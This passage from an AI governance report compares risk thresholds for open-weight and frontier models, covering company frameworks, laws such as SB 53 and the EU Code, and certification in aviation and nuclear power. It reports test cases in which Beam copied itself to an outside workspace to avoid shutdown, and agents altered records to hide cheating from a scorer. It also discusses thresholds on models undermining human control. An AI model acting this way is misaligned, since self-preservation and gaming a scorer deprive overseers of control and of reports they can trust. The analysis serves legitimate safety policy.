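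Later studies with the same design are hard to find, although Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before open release. Published tests of 2026 models mostly use the models as released. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology. The model refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks. An attacker could therefore skip the first stage of OpenAI's procedure, but the test didn't measure what the second stage would add.

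### Counting only the harm a release adds

Marginal risk is the harm expected if a developer releases a model, minus the harm expected if it doesn't. The argument for judging releases this way is that if people can already download something just as dangerous, holding back one more model protects almost nobody, and everyone loses its benefits.

Reflection judged Beam by this standard, comparing it with 12 other open-weight models. It rated Beam "Limited" in all four of its categories of severe risk, meaning that Beam doesn't materially shift the balance between attack and defence or expand the threats beyond what comparable open-weight models already allow.

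The biology results show how much the choice of standard matters. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of the 13 models, and 31% was enough to beat the median expert. A rule with its threshold at the median expert would have blocked Beam's release. Beam easily passes the marginal test, because all 12 rivals also beat the median expert and four scored within about a point of Beam.

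Reflection also gave 20 people without a science background five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, a strong Chinese open-weight model. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but 17 of the 20 scored zero, and one Kimi user accounted for most of that group's total. Reflection concluded only that neither model gives novices material help. The trial provides little evidence about what a professional team could do after retraining Beam.

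The main objection is that small additions add up. Suppose a regulator allows any open-weight release whose time horizon is at most 10% longer than that of the best open-weight model so far. If the best one starts at 5 hours, then after n releases that each use the full allowance, the horizon is

5 × 1.1^n hours.

The twelfth release reaches 15.7 hours and the thirteenth 17.3, past the 16-hour line, although no release added more than 10%. Thirteen isn't a large number, since *How far behind is open-source AI?* had counted 23 releases by June 2026 that each beat every earlier open-weight model. Wallace and colleagues themselves raise the problem of small increases adding up, and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

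The baseline also depends on what other companies have released. If one careless company publishes a dangerous model, every other company can match it and truthfully report no marginal risk, so the least careful developer sets the limit for all of them. It also matters whether the baseline includes closed models, because a company that hosts its model can notice when someone gets around the refusals to misuse it, and can close the account. Zhang adds that even well-meaning evaluators often struggle to agree on what the world would look like without the release.

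A regulator could keep the useful part of the argument by fixing the baseline's date. If every release in a given year has to stay within 10% of the best open-weight model available on 1 January, the increases can't accumulate during the year. But a company might then have to hold back a model even though someone else had published an equivalent in March. The regulator would also have to avoid resetting the baseline to the latest release every January, because the increases would then compound from year to year.

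### How far behind open-weight models are

In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, 3.4 months behind the first closed model to reach the same score on a general index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The widest gap on that measure was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on its index of general ability.

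The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

These figures also depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Some developers may have trained on material close to the public questions, which would make their models look better than they are.

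A lag in months translates roughly into a ratio of time horizons. If the leading hacking horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, a lag of six and a half months means a horizon about 2.6 times shorter. When the best closed model reaches 16 hours, the best open-weight one should be at about 6. A fourfold gain like the one the specialists got from M would erase that lead, taking the open-weight model to about 24 hours. Goemans and colleagues argue more generally that extra inference can shrink the lead, and that rules aimed at models largely depend on closed models keeping it.

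If closed models have already passed a threshold, a rule that binds only their developers helps for just a few months, until open-weight models catch up. In August 2026, OpenAI couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached Critical in cybersecurity. If open-weight models keep trailing closed ones in hacking by the same amount of time, one would match Astra around February or March 2027. It could take somewhat longer, since the lag is usually measured from a closed model's release and Astra was still unreleased in August.

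Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes that there is little point in arguing about access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos when open-weight models are catching up. This goes too far, because defenders can do a lot with six months' notice if they get the stronger model first. But because open-weight models are catching up, a regulator should decide what to do about them at about the time a closed model crosses the threshold. By the time an open-weight model crosses it, the developer may be days from publishing it.

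### The case for openness

Most of the benefits of open weights come from the same loss of developer control that causes the risks. Outside researchers can examine a model's internal workings, repeat the developer's tests and look for faults the developer missed. Hospitals and law firms can run a model without sending their data to anyone, and people can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. Openness also keeps a handful of companies from deciding who gets to use advanced AI.

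Open weights also help investigators. Nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the research model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in. If that model's weights had been public, any laboratory with enough hardware could have rerun it.

Hugging Face used an open-weight model to work out what those agents had done. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried leading hosted models, but the analysis required submitting large volumes of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. None of the attack data, or the stolen credentials in it, left the company.

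This is good evidence that defenders need a capable model that won't refuse them, but weaker evidence that everyone should have one. A provider could offer verified security teams a hosted version with fewer refusals, although using it here would have meant sending the stolen credentials outside Hugging Face. GLM-5.2 was useful partly because it refuses so little, which would also make it useful to an attacker. Hugging Face says its experience isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and recommends that companies choose and vet a model they can run themselves before they need it.

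The incident counts against one common picture of the danger, because the attackers were a closed company's models, running on that company's computers with reduced safeguards, and an open-weight model helped the victim. Whether attackers or defenders gain more from open weights in general is uncertain. Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one success while a defender has to guard every way in, and cites early polling of experts that suggests attackers have a short-term advantage.

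### Does release need a lower line?

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because more people can access it and nobody controls the conditions of use. Their argument is more persuasive because a company that publishes its own weights helped write it. They also think thresholds could rise again as defences improve, since the same ability does less damage in a society that is prepared for it.

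Whether the threshold should be lower, and by how much, depends on what the certifier has measured. If the certifier tested the model as released, the threshold has to be lower to allow for what people will do to it after release. If the certifier has already fine-tuned the model and given it a strong scaffold and a large budget, the score already includes part of that allowance, and lowering the threshold by the full amount would count that part twice.

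The remaining issue is time. In the margin formula, the factor g allows for better techniques that appear while a certificate is valid. A certificate for published weights can't usefully expire, so g has to cover the whole time people use the model. With the same illustrative inputs as before, a hosted model on a six-month certificate passes if it measures below 5.8 hours, while a published model that people use for two years has to measure below 2.0 hours. M therefore passes only as a hosted model.

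Two years may be too long if much better open-weight models soon replace M, because people would stop working on it. But if the same rule blocks the release of those better models, M stays the best one available and people put all their effort into it. A certifier therefore can't assume a model will have a short life without also predicting which other releases the regulator will allow.

Hosted and open-weight releases can therefore share the same danger level, 16 hours in the hands of anyone who can get the model, but they need different pass marks on the test. The same duty also affects them differently. If crossing the threshold obliges a developer to protect the weights, a hosted model can cross it and stay on sale. Publishing the weights would immediately break that duty, so the rule bans open-weight release above the threshold. That is defensible when the harm could be very large, but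 lawmakers should choose it knowingly.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. So far the worst incidents have happened inside closed companies, which have the computing power to run tens of thousands of agents at once. But a closed company can withdraw a model that misbehaves, as OpenAI did. In one scenario from Reflection's own tests, Beam learned that its operators would shut it down before it could finish a job, and it began copying itself to an outside workspace so that a copy could complete the work. It usually acknowledged beforehand that this wasn't allowed. Reflection notes that such tests don't show whether Beam could get past real controls. Reflection can train this behavior out of the next version, but not out of the copies people already have.

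A developer can delay publishing the weights, which is irreversible. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access and offered it as a hosted service, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. A certifier could use each stage to run worst-case tests and watch what customers do with the model. If testers find after publication that the model exceeds the threshold, the regulator can ask hosting sites to remove it and warn the people most likely to be attacked, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep using them.

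## What the thresholds now in use measure

The wording of the applicable rules determines whether a company may publish M's weights or run M as an agent on its own servers. Companies wrote most of the thresholds now in use, and lawmakers have built on them. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

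Companies usually call their autonomy thresholds "capability thresholds." Many of the clauses measure capability, but others measure how heavily people rely on a model and what it can access, and a few measure the pace of AI research. That pace is an effect in the world, separate from any model's capability, propensity or deployed configuration, and nobody can measure it by testing one model.

### Reliance and access in Anthropic's policy

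Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, lists four thresholds in a column headed "Capability or usage threshold". The two for chemical and biological weapons measure a model's capability to help a specified type of actor. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

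Anthropic's higher threshold covers new kinds of weapon. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In footnotes, Anthropic explains that the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, that "a small number" means something like hundreds, and that "otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This is close to a rule based on an actor with stated resources, but it sets no deadline. The fixed 2023 baseline avoids the main weakness of judging releases by marginal risk, which is that each new release raises the baseline for the next.

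The row on misaligned AI, by contrast, applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. The first two conditions describe the deployed configuration, and the third describes a capability. M would stay below this threshold as a document reader, but might cross it as an agent that edits the code for training its successor. Anthropic expects the row to matter first inside major AI companies, where a model could also tamper with the evidence about its safety.

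This threshold depends on whether the systems could carry out sabotage "if directed toward this goal", on purpose or by accident. Propensity comes in only at the next step, when a developer above the threshold has to argue that its systems won't commit sabotage. The developer can point to abilities its systems lack, to monitoring and limits on access, or to evidence that its models don't tend to deceive people. Anthropic used all three kinds of claim in its August 2026 risk report.

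That seems a good way to use weak evidence about propensity. A developer can find out what its models have access to by looking at its own systems, so it can tell that the row applies without a reliable propensity test. If a test that found no worrying propensities could keep a model below the threshold, the developer would never have to make the rest of the argument. However, "highly relied on", "extensive" and "moderate" have no numbers attached, so two companies with the same set-up could classify it differently.

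### A threshold on the pace of progress

The last row in Anthropic's table is about automated research. It names energy, robotics, weapons and AI as fields where very fast progress could threaten international security, but for now Anthropic assesses only AI research. Anthropic counts the threshold as met in either of two cases:

- Its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
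- AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of the automation of AI research.

The first case is a capability with a cost limit. If the research staff cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work would count at $5 billion a year but not at $6 billion.

The second case concerns the effect of automation. Anthropic must observe or expect overall AI capabilities to progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The new rate must also be double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Automation, and not just extra staff or computation, must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

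"Double the rate" means as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two. Progress of this kind multiplies. If a normal year brings three times the computation and three times the algorithmic efficiency, the combined gain is a factor of 9. In general, if s is the gain in a normal year and k is the acceleration, then

gain in one year = s^k,

so a doubled rate gives 9² = 81, not 18.

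Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because progress also depends on computation. If, for illustration, the rate grows with the square root of research labour when computation is fixed, doubling productivity would speed up progress by a factor of only about 1.4, and doubling the rate would take four times the productivity. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant the rate of progress, after readers pointed out that the earlier wording could mean either.

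A model's effect on research progress depends partly on the company using it. Suppose two companies run identical models as research agents, but only the first has enough spare chips to run the experiments the agents design. Its progress doubles, while the second company's barely changes. A capability test would give both models the same score, but the effect threshold covers only the first company.

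Anthropic changed the wording again in July 2026 to cover cases where other things slow research down. For example, a chip shortage might cut the rate of progress to half the fastest past rate without AI. If AI tools brought it back up to that past rate, progress would be twice as fast as without them but no faster than before. Anthropic wouldn't count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might simply continue and Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement.

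This is defensible, but it can miss a speedup from AI when something else is slowing progress. If the shortage in the example ended and the tools still doubled the pace, progress would jump from 1 to 2 without any change in the models. A company that wanted earlier warning would also track how much faster it was progressing than it would without AI, though this is harder to estimate.

Anthropic's earlier autonomy thresholds measured what a model could do. Its original 2023 policy had one for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this into a checkpoint that only prompted further evaluation, because it no longer thought such abilities called for its stronger safeguards. In March 2025 it split its AI research threshold in two, one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatic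 acceleration.

By February 2026 Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached the entry-level threshold, and the decision took more subjective judgment than it liked. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy, and the current table has no entry-level row. An effect threshold can still be informative after models have saturated the capability tests, but the effect may show up late.

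### Anthropic's November 2026 announcement

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its public share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing with Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, in which Anthropic wrote that it didn't think this model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, since the report is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is going.

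The argument for counting expectations is that benchmark trends show faster progress only after the work that produced it is over, so a company that waits for them makes its safety decision too late. Anthropic's filings support this. In October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

The objection is that outsiders can't check an expectation. In the filing, Anthropic gave no date or size for the expected speed-up and didn't identify the models that would bring it about. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from passing on some of what it saw, including the forecasts for future models. A company that announces it has met a threshold probably isn't exaggerating, because the announcement brings duties and bad press. An announcement that it doesn't expect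 to meet one deserves much more suspicion, and the public would be no better able to check it.

The measured acceleration is close to the threshold of 2. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a broad benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The chance that the true figure is above 2 is therefore not far from even. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

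The result also depends on which models the analyst can see. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one can argue from public models alone for a single jump when the Mythos models appeared and otherwise no change in the rate. Including the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A regulator without access to internal scores could therefore reach the opposite verdict from an analyst who has them. The company could also keep the measured rate down by not benchmarking its newest models.

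Anthropic and METR had already disagreed about an earlier date. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. Cotra, of METR, read the later assessment as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

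The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty, so the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof, as it did with Opus 4.5's time horizon. If a regulator had to prove that the threshold had been crossed, Anthropic might stay below it through many more months of fast progress.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. The threshold is an early warning, so crossing it doesn't prove danger. The duties that follow a crossing fit this purpose fairly well. Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, assess alignment systematically, and have at least one outsider review its risk reports. It also plans to log all critical AI development and have AI systems search the logs for threats from people and other AI systems. It recommends further measures for the whole industry, including security that holds against leading states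 and insiders up to the chief executive, but doesn't promise to take them alone.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposes writing something similar into law, with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". A speed limit would restrict an effect, and it would need a much better measurement than a threshold that only triggers security work and reports, because a company held to a limit of 2 would have strong reasons to contest an estimate with a plausible range of 1.1 to 2.9.

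### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity and for AI self-improvement. The cybersecurity levels are capability thresholds. A model reaches High, for example, if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI was judging this kind of ability when it found that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra.

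The self-improvement levels are defined partly by a model's effects. A model reaches High if its impact, compared with 2024, equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it is a research agent that outperforms human scientists, or if it can bring about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep doing so for several months. OpenAI treats the first as a leading indicator and the second as a lagging one.

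OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI's effect on the pace of progress is a fivefold speed-up, while Anthropic's is a doubling. A company whose pace had tripled because of AI would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. OpenAI measures the calendar time each model generation takes, while Anthropic measures the overall capability gained per year. A company that released generations more often, with a smaller improvement in each, could look faster if OpenAI's measure were applied carelessly.

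OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has tiers for loss of control that mix ability, deception and autonomy. This makes sense, because a model that people can't control probably has some of each, but it makes the tiers harder to apply. "Deception" can be a capability (the model deceives people well when told to) or a propensity (it deceives them unasked), and each needs its own test. The result also depends on whether a tier joins its criteria with "and" or "or". M can work on long tasks and occasionally takes an unauthorised step, but nobody has caught it deceiving anyone. It would be below a tier that required both long-range ability and deception, but above one that required only one of them.

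Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, but not all of those in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) measure capability alone. A model reaches the cybersecurity level if it helps attackers enough to add severe expected harm. That harm depends on how well defended the targets are, so the same model could drop back below the level if defences improved.

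Google DeepMind has two thresholds for AI research, one based on an effect and the other on a capability. The effect threshold is reached when a model substantially speeds up AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The capability threshold is reached when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. Anthropic's equivalent covers its whole research staff, but the models can cost up to five times as much, so it's unclear which company's threshold a given model would reach first.

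Google DeepMind also has levels for a model's ability to work against its overseers. A model reaches the first level when it understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, that without further protection the company can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. This level measures the model's ability to undermine control rather than its tendency to do so, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer.

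### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. It did so as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model had reached that level. An argument followed about which safeguards this required. The *Preparedness Framework* called for safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer, as well as against misuse by customers.

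OpenAI called its framework's wording ambiguous and read it as requiring misalignment safeguards only when a model has both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy. In the framework, long-range autonomy means the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without a person directing it. OpenAI judged from proxy tests and its own experts' opinion that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't have this ability.

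The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, read the framework as requiring these safeguards whenever a model was High in cybersecurity. On that reading, OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards it had promised. SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

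The Midas Project thought the duty applied to any model that is High in cybersecurity. OpenAI thought it applied only if the model also had long-range autonomy. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity but did not have long-range autonomy, so whether the duty applied depended on whether the rule included the second condition.

OpenAI's reading makes some sense as policy. A model that can find a software flaw but loses track of its work after an hour is unlikely to escape its developer's control, so safeguards against the model's own plans would add little. The safeguards also cost money and slow down staff who use the model.

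But there are good reasons to side with the Midas Project. The public should be able to read the promises made to it, and a condition that the company explains only when it releases a model is hard to distinguish from an exemption. The *Preparedness Framework* also treated long-range autonomy as a subject for research, without levels like those for cybersecurity, so there was no agreed test for it. And OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity on inconclusive evidence, where the precaution brought safeguards it was ready to apply, but accepted proxy tests as enough to treat long-range autonomy as absent.

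Proxy tests make it easy to miss the second condition. If a proxy test ran M only in the public scaffold, M would seem to lack long-range autonomy, and the safeguards would not apply.

The dispute suggests some rules for drafting:

- Write "and" or "or" between conditions, and don't leave the connection to a heading or a footnote.
- Give each condition its own test, including the scaffold and budget, before any model comes near the line.
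- Say what happens when no good test exists. If the second condition works as an exemption, the safe default is that the duty applies.
- Publish a new interpretation as an amendment, before the release that depends on it.

With these changes, OpenAI's version of the clause might have required misalignment safeguards for a model that is High in cybersecurity unless the company showed that the model's time horizon was below, for example, 8 hours when tested with a stated token budget and fine-tuning to remove refusals. The Midas Project might still have thought this rule too weak, but both sides would have known whether GPT-5.3-Codex met it.

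### What lawmakers chose

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists capabilities, propensities and affordances as separate sources of risk. The capabilities include acting autonomously and automating AI research. The propensities include deceiving people and resisting changes to the model's goals. The affordances and related factors include access to tools, the level of human oversight, how the provider releases the model and the number of users.

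The Code requires providers to define their own measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and allows them to add propensities or estimates of risk. Putting capabilities first fits the evidence, because a measured propensity is a poor reason to clear a model. But since each provider writes its own tiers, two providers can follow the Code and still set very different thresholds for autonomy.

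SB 53, which California passed in 2025, covers developers based on how much computation they used to train a model, not on the model's autonomy. The cutoff is 10^26 operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework with their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, follow it, and report serious incidents. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million. A regulator can check computation and revenue from records, so coverage doesn't depend on which scaffold a model is tested with. But the law would not cover a small company that built a very capable agent with less computation.

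SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes autonomy. It covers single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, including those in which a model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The first kind depends partly on the deployed configuration, and the second on what the model does.

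SB 53 comes closest to measuring propensity in its reporting rules. Developers must report a model that uses deception against them to get around their controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. Using spontaneity as a reason to report, rather than as a condition for approval, is sensible. The Hugging Face incident would still be a hard case, because the agents altered records to hide cheating from a scorer in a test of hacking, not of deception. The exception for tests probably wouldn't apply, but it is debatable whether fooling a scorer shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

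The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is much stricter. Congress hasn't passed the bill, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits.

A ban on traits needs very careful wording because there is no lesser duty to fall back on. It has to specify whether a system has a trait as soon as a skilled team could bring it out, or only once the system shows it in use. M's document reader would be illegal under the first definition and legal under the second. Recursive self-improvement, an obvious candidate for a ban, is really a research process involving models, chips and people, not a trait of a model, so a ban on it would have to apply to companies' conduct.

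### Thresholds common to all companies

A July 2026 proposal, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calls for thresholds that all companies share. OpenAI and Google DeepMind base their cybersecurity thresholds on different things, so customers and regulators who read that a model is "below the threshold" learn little unless they know whose threshold it is.

Competition makes the problem worse. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

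Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment in only two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model over the automated research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic has fallen behind them. Both promises require Anthropic to compare itself with other companies, which is difficult while each company defines its threshold differently. The comparison also leaves Anthropic room to decide that the evidence isn't clear enough. Anthropic would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough. It also wants countries to use similar standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom.

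Even if the companies used the same wording, the verdict on M would still depend on how each certifier tested it. The companies would also have to use the same actor, budget and scoring of attempts to cheat.

Effects are the hardest to harmonise, because each company has its own baseline. Suppose company A's effective computation normally grows by a factor of 4 a year and company B's by a factor of 9. Under a rule like Anthropic's, A would cross the threshold at a factor of 16 and B at a factor of 81. B could then grow by a factor of 50, much faster than A, and still be below its own threshold. An industry-wide baseline would fix this, but a company that was already growing faster than average for reasons unrelated to AI would start closer to the threshold.

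Common thresholds also carry a risk. If every company uses the same threshold and it is set in the wrong place, no company's framework will reveal the mistake. A reasonable compromise would be to share a minimum set of thresholds and tests and let each company add stricter ones. This would work best for capabilities, because outside evaluators can run the same test on every company's models.

| Text | Object | Test | Consequence |
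|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, chemical and biological weapons | Capability, for a stated actor | Case-by-case argument from evaluations | Safeguards against misuse and theft |
| Anthropic, misaligned AI | Deployed configuration and capability | Reliance, access and capacity for subterfuge | Argument that the systems won't commit sabotage |
| Anthropic, automated research | Capability or effect | Replacing all research staff within five times the cost, or doubled progress | Security projects, full logging, outside review |
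| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Capability | Evaluations and expert judgment | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
| OpenAI, self-improvement at Critical | Capability or effect | Superhuman research agent, or a new generation in a fifth of the time | Safeguards during development |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Capability, expected harm or effect, depending on the level | Evaluations with alerts set below each level | Further protections and a safety case |
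| EU Code of Practice | Capability, with propensity optional | Measurable tiers that the provider defines | Provider must show that the risk is acceptable |
| SB 53 | Training computation and revenue | Company records | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | Listed traits | Whether a system has one of them | Ban |

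## Separate approval of design and of operation in aviation and nuclear power

Current company and legal thresholds put nearly all duties on the developer. A hospital that gives M control of its servers needs no permission under any of them. Aviation and nuclear regulators require separate approvals for design and operation. A design certification approves a type of product, such as an airliner or a reactor, and an operating approval lets a particular company use an approved design under stated conditions. A similar split could suit AI, because the developer largely determines what a model can do, while the operator usually decides what to connect it to.

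### Four permissions for an airliner

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, requires four permissions before an airline can carry passengers on a new type of aircraft.

| Permission | Holder | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | Designer | Drawings, analyses and tests showing that the design meets every applicable standard |
| Production certificate | Manufacturer | An audit of the factory's quality system |
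| Airworthiness certificate | Owner of one aircraft | That aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly |
| Operating certificate | Airline | Maintenance, training and procedures good enough for the flights it plans |

According to *Airworthiness*, a guide to US and European certification, a type certificate records that the design meets the requirements but doesn't authorise anyone to fly. The FAA's *How it Works* describes how the agency works closely with applicants so that they know exactly which standards they have to meet.

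The expensive testing happens once, on the design. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, a manufacturer with a production certificate can get an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft it builds without further proof. Each aircraft's certificate still matters because a factory can fit a part badly and an owner can neglect repairs.

### Twin-engine flights far from an airport

When a twin-engine airliner loses one engine over the ocean, it must reach an airport on the other. US rules therefore keep these aircraft within 60 minutes' flying time of an adequate airport, at their one-engine speed in still air, unless the FAA authorises a longer time. The FAA calls flights beyond that limit extended operations, or ETOPS, and began allowing them in 1985, under close monitoring, because newer twins were more reliable. Its 2007 rule, *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes*,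 treats approval of the aircraft type separately from requirements for the airline.

To get the type approved, a manufacturer usually relies on the service record of that combination of airframe and engine. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* requires at least 250,000 engine-hours across the world fleet, about what 31 twin-engine aircraft accumulate in a year if each flies 4,000 hours. It also limits how often engines shut down in flight, depending on the longest diversion the manufacturer wants approved.

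| Longest diversion | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Equivalent in 250,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12.5 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 5 |
| Over 180 minutes | 0.01 | 2.5 |

A simple calculation shows why longer diversions need better engines. Let r be the shutdown rate per engine-hour, T the length of the flight in hours and D the length of the diversion. The chance that one engine stops and the other then stops during the diversion is roughly

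2rT × rD = 2r²TD.

If a twin-engine aircraft has 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, the chance that one engine shuts down on a ten-hour flight and the other independently shuts down during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 42 million. At a rate of 0.05, the chance is about 1 in 7 million. Because this risk is proportional to the square of the shutdown rate, halving the rate allows a diversion four times as long at the same risk.

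The calculation assumes that the engines fail independently, which would not be true if a mechanic made the same mistake on both. US rules therefore generally stop an airline from servicing the same critical system on both engines during one maintenance visit. Approving the design could not deal with this risk, because it comes from the airline's maintenance.

A manufacturer can also get approval before the aircraft has any service record, but this requires much more testing. It must run the propulsion system through a long test and take it apart for inspection, fly diversions of the maximum length with one engine off, and report problems and proposed fixes to the FAA. An intermediate route requires 15,000 engine-hours in service and most of the same tests.

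Design approval for extended operations (ETOPS) covers an aircraft only in a listed configuration, with listed maintenance and procedures. The flight manual must also state that the design approval "does not constitute operational approval to conduct ETOPS".

An airline needs its own approval to fly ETOPS, separate from the approval of the aircraft's design. Under the FAA's *ETOPS Type Design Approval Basis*, an airline generally can't fly ETOPS unless the FAA has approved the aircraft type and each aircraft matches the listed configuration. The FAA also reviews the airline's maintenance programme and staff. For example, an airline that moves from 120-minute to 138-minute ETOPS has to train its mechanics, dispatchers and crews in the differences. Two airlines can therefore own identical aircraft when only one is allowed to fly the direct route across an ocean.

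### Reactors in the United States and Britain

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has traditionally licensed a plant in two steps, a construction permit and then an operating licence. Its Part 52 rules let it certify a standard design first. A company that wants to build the design then applies for a combined licence, which covers construction and operation at one site.

In October 2026, the NRC renewed its certification of Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor until 2066. Newsroom America's *NRC Renews Westinghouse AP1000 Design Certification Through 2066* (2026) reports that the renewal doesn't authorise anyone to site, build or run a plant. Applicants still need approval for safety, security and environmental matters at their own site. The NRC also had to approve nearly 200 licence amendments during the construction and startup of two AP1000s at Vogtle in Georgia, so certification had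 left much unsettled.

A combined licence doesn't allow a company to switch on whatever it has built. It lists inspections, tests and analyses, with the result each must produce. The NRC's *Operation under a combined license* sets out the last steps:

- The company tells the NRC when it plans to load fuel, at least 270 days ahead.
- The NRC publishes a notice at least 180 days ahead. People whose interests the plant may affect then have 60 days to ask for a hearing, and must show that the plant fails a criterion in a way that matters for safety.
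- The NRC may allow interim operation during a hearing if the public would still have adequate protection.
- The company can't operate the reactor until the NRC finds that the plant meets the criteria.

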